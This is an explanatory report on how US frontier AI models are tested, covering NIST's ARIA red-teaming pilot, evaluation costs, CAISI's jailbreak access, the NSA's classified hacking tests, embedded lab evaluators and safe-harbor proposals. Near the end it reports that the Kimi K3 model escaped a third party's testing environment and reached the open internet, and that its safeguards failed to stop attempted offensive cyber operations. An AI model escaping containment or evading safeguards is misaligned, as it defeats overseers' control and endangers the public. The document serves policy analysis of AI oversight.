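The online red teaming also served as a qualifying round. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) had announced a competition by Humane Intelligence and NIST, with a second round at a conference on machine learning in information security in Arlington, Virginia. The second round took place on 24–26 October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues say the organisers drew its red teamers from the 30 highest scorers online, and they refer to the partner in this round only as an undisclosed part of the US government.

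This time, four companies or other owners volunteered office products as targets. The products' abilities included generating video and answering questions about documents. Two teams tried to produce failures in six categories of risk from NIST's guide to generative AI. They also assessed whether the guide was useful to red teamers.

According to a participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), the teams wrote up the weaknesses they had found, but the report never came out. The participant noted that this was in January 2025 and left readers to draw their own conclusions, presumably about the change of president that month. The post offers no evidence beyond the timing, and NIST did publish the ARIA pilot's results, including those from red teaming, ten months into the new administration. Kennedy and colleagues have since described how the October exercise worked, but not which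 attacks succeeded, so other companies can't check their own products for the same faults.

ARIA did not grow as planned. NIST had scheduled a first full evaluation for spring 2025 and intended to release anonymised conversations after each series. The programme's list of resources, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, includes no conversations from the pilot. NIST's *Human-Centered SI*, last updated on 28 October 2026, describes ARIA as completed work and links only to results from the pilot.

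NIST is now explaining to others how to run such tests. The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026 in NIST's publications index, sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The consortium's annotation group is preparing the accompanying tool kit. NIST has also drafted a more general four-stage method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, that organisations can use to design tests around their own goals.

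An organisation that follows the manual still has to find its own testers and annotators. People did all the annotation at the start, and Schwartz and colleagues expected to automate part of it only after validating the method.

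## Who has the computers and the access to test frontier models?

Evaluators of AI agents seldom report what their tests cost, but Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) do in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. An average run used about 115,000 tokens, the word fragments that model developers charge for.

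Prices vary widely around that average. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Someone who wants to test the most capable models can't save much by switching to cheaper ones.

The $40,000 also leaves out staff time. Before Kapoor and colleagues wrote common software for running benchmarks, setting one up could take a person a week, and running it one task at a time could take weeks more. They cut the running time to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of rented virtual machines. They also had to discard the results from one of the agent programs for the airline customer-service tasks, because they found a data leak in it only after paying for its runs.

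A university group with a grant could afford a study of this size. Repeating every run five times, as the Princeton researchers did to measure reliability, would raise the cost to about $200,000. Longer tasks would raise it much more. If each run used a hundred times as many tokens at the same prices, the study would cost about $4 million even without the repeats, or two-fifths of the yearly budget of the government's own testing centre.

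With a closed model, most of that money goes to the developer, whose computers run the model. The tester needs only ordinary machines to run the tasks and score the results. Anyone can download an open model's files, so the tester can run it on any sufficiently powerful computer, including a borrowed one.

### Borrowing a public computer

The National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers in the United States can apply to it for time on computers that agencies and companies contribute. The Department of Energy's national laboratories award time on their supercomputers in a similar way. Applicants have to propose a project and wait for a decision, which suits a planned study better than an urgent check of a newly released model. Researchers who are awarded computer time also don't gain the right to a copy of a closed model.

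A bill in Congress would create a programme specifically for testing. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on 26 February with one other Republican and two Democrats, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Section 102 of the bill as introduced would give NIST and the Energy Department a year to set up a joint testbed programme, open to companies of all sizes. The agencies could use the national laboratories' computers, and classified testbeds where necessary. They would give priority to security risks, such as AI systems hacking autonomously or helping people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

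The bill would require the two agencies to work out how much computing each test needs, look for ways to reduce it and, where practicable, design tests for low, medium and high computing budgets. A low-budget test might be a few hundred short questions, and a high-budget one might let an agent work for days. Low-budget tests would let a small company check its own product. But they can underestimate a model, because agents often achieve more with more computing, so a reassuring result on a low-budget test wouldn't rule out danger.

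Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, could volunteer them for testing, as could makers of agents and robots that use such models. The confidentiality rules favour the volunteers. Only NIST and the company could see material that the company deemed confidential, and that material would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Read literally, this would exclude the Energy Department, even when its laboratories were running the test. The agencies could release aggregated results with identifying details removed, so a hospital might learn how a group of models performed without learning which one failed. This secrecy seems hard to reconcile with the bill's definition of a testbed, which calls for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing".

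The programme would end seven years after the bill became law. Section 102 names no sum of money for it.

### What the government's testers get

NIST's testing centre, called CAISI until this autumn, has had the widest access to frontier models of any American body outside the laboratories, among those whose access terms are public. NIST described its agreements with the laboratories to an advisory committee in March 2026. The centre gets models before and after release. The laboratories waive their terms of service so that its staff can jailbreak the models, which means getting past their safeguards. They often also supply a version with reduced safeguards, so that staff can measure what the model could do for someone who had jailbroken it. The centre shares its results with the laboratories in confidence to help them improve their safeguards.

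In May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AI Law Wiki (2026) adds that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. There, government experts can test models using secret knowledge about weapons or software flaws, which they could not enter into a company's ordinary chat window.

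NIST's centre doesn't have all the necessary expertise. It chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose other members in March were the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The other members help design and run the tests, and the findings go to national security officials.

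The centre has a different kind of contract with outside groups such as METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), the research organisation RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. NIST lists the benefits as access to private benchmarks and proprietary data, and the ability to share benchmarks that the centre has improved, but doesn't list access to unreleased models. The consortium's members fall under the same heading, so joining the consortium helps an organisation contribute to tests but doesn't give it access to a frontier model.

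Outsiders can't easily check the agreements with developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that, within the month, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the May agreements and gave no explanation.

### A classified test for hacking

In June, President Trump gave the leading part in one area of testing to the NSA, the agency responsible for electronic spying and for protecting the government's most sensitive networks. Section 3 of his Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

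1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of tests and a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them.

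Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before publication as Breaking Defense (2026) described, so the public may wait longer. The order rules out any compulsory licence for new models. Breaking Defense also pointed out that developers can decline to share their models but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. But the agency would struggle to assess an unreleased model without the developer's help.

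NIST has a minor part in the process. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design it, but the order doesn't name NIST among those the NSA's director consults before deciding on a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the agencies' deadline for producing the voluntary framework at 1 August. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. Officials did not disclose the document, the measures they would use or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

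Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies on 7 August for the text, the list of participants, the terms and the legal authority. It then sued, arguing in the *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the secret review. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

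Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the framework secret favours large firms, which have read it, over open-source developers, whom the White House largely left out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a test without knowing what triggers it. The rules for taking part could be published even though the test questions have to stay secret.

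### Did the centre stop publishing?

On 9 June, a week after the order, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises his report as saying that CAISI was told to pause public reports while the government put the order into effect.

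Politicians from both parties took the report seriously. In his *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre's reports had been blocked. Both letters relied on press reports, so neither independently confirms the instruction.

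Despite the halt, in July the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Khanna quotes the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But he complains that the centre no longer publishes what it learns about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's 2025 AI plan it was supposed to study them and publish as appropriate. In November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Most likely, officials now decide case by case what to publish, and have been more willing to release a warning about a Chinese model than reports on American ones.

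The White House's influence over the centre had grown by then. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that six months earlier the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd had addressed his letter to both men.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

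Two laboratories have begun letting outside evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

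OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such an evaluator can examine what customers never see, such as a model still in training or agents that a company uses only internally. On paper, it also has a firmer right to publish than the government's centre appears to have. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. An evaluator that wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

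### Testing as a customer

Academics and independent researchers mostly use frontier models as any customer does, through a chat page or a paid programming interface, with the safeguards on.

Outside researchers can't be sure which model they are testing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name. Services that resell access to many models may deliver a compressed version, which can behave differently from the original. Two researchers testing a month apart may therefore get different results because of a change that neither could see.

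Developers' terms of service are another obstacle. They commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, which is reasonable because criminals try to do so, but safety researchers have to try the same things. CAISI gets a waiver, while a graduate student who runs the same test may lose their account and could, in principle, be sued.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Developers would also let an independent party, such as a university, help decide who qualifies. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more in daily work, because a company can suspend an account immediately without going to court. It is also harder to make than a promise not to sue, because the company has to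 distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal protection for security researchers to some academic research on model safety.

### How many people should be able to look?

The case for restricting access is strongest for hacking, because a model that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes the June order as an attempt to give defenders a head start. The White House cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, after worries that the longer period would hold American laboratories back against China. In a published reaction, experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomed the classified tests as a step towards managing such risks more systematically.

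Each additional tester is also another place from which a model or a trade secret can leak, and testing itself can be dangerous. Khanna's letter cites reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a third party's testing environment in August and reached the open internet. A detailed account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model would show others how to do the same.

These are good reasons to limit who handles an unreleased model and to withhold the most dangerous details, but not to hide every result. A tester can publish a model's score, how many attempts it had and how certain the score is without revealing the questions. CAISI's public assessment of Kimi K3 included a finding about offensive hacking, which is also the subject of the classified process.

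The best argument for wider access is that testers make mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their runs, and reading such logs had already exposed a data leak that ruined one set of their results. A mistake in a classified test could go unnoticed for much longer. If the NSA's test missed a dangerous ability, the model would not be covered, so the developer would not have to hand it over, and attackers might be the first to discover the error. If the NSA set the threshold too low, harmless models would be delayed for weeks, and no outsider could show that the delay was unnecessary.

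The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for giving the NSA's director authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside check. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the paper, proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

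The agencies may not be able to do the work alone. The Brennan Center notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The research centres would add people and a second opinion, but their review would have to fit into a short period. Automated tests might be fast enough, since Kapoor and colleagues ran whole benchmarks in hours, but studies of how much a model helps human attackers take longer.

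Liu's assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The centres she names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to say that an NSA test is wrong. They would also work in secret, so nobody outside could repeat their checks. Under her other proposal, which has fewer drawbacks, NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a small software company could then find out whether it qualifies for early access, and no one would have to declassify a test.
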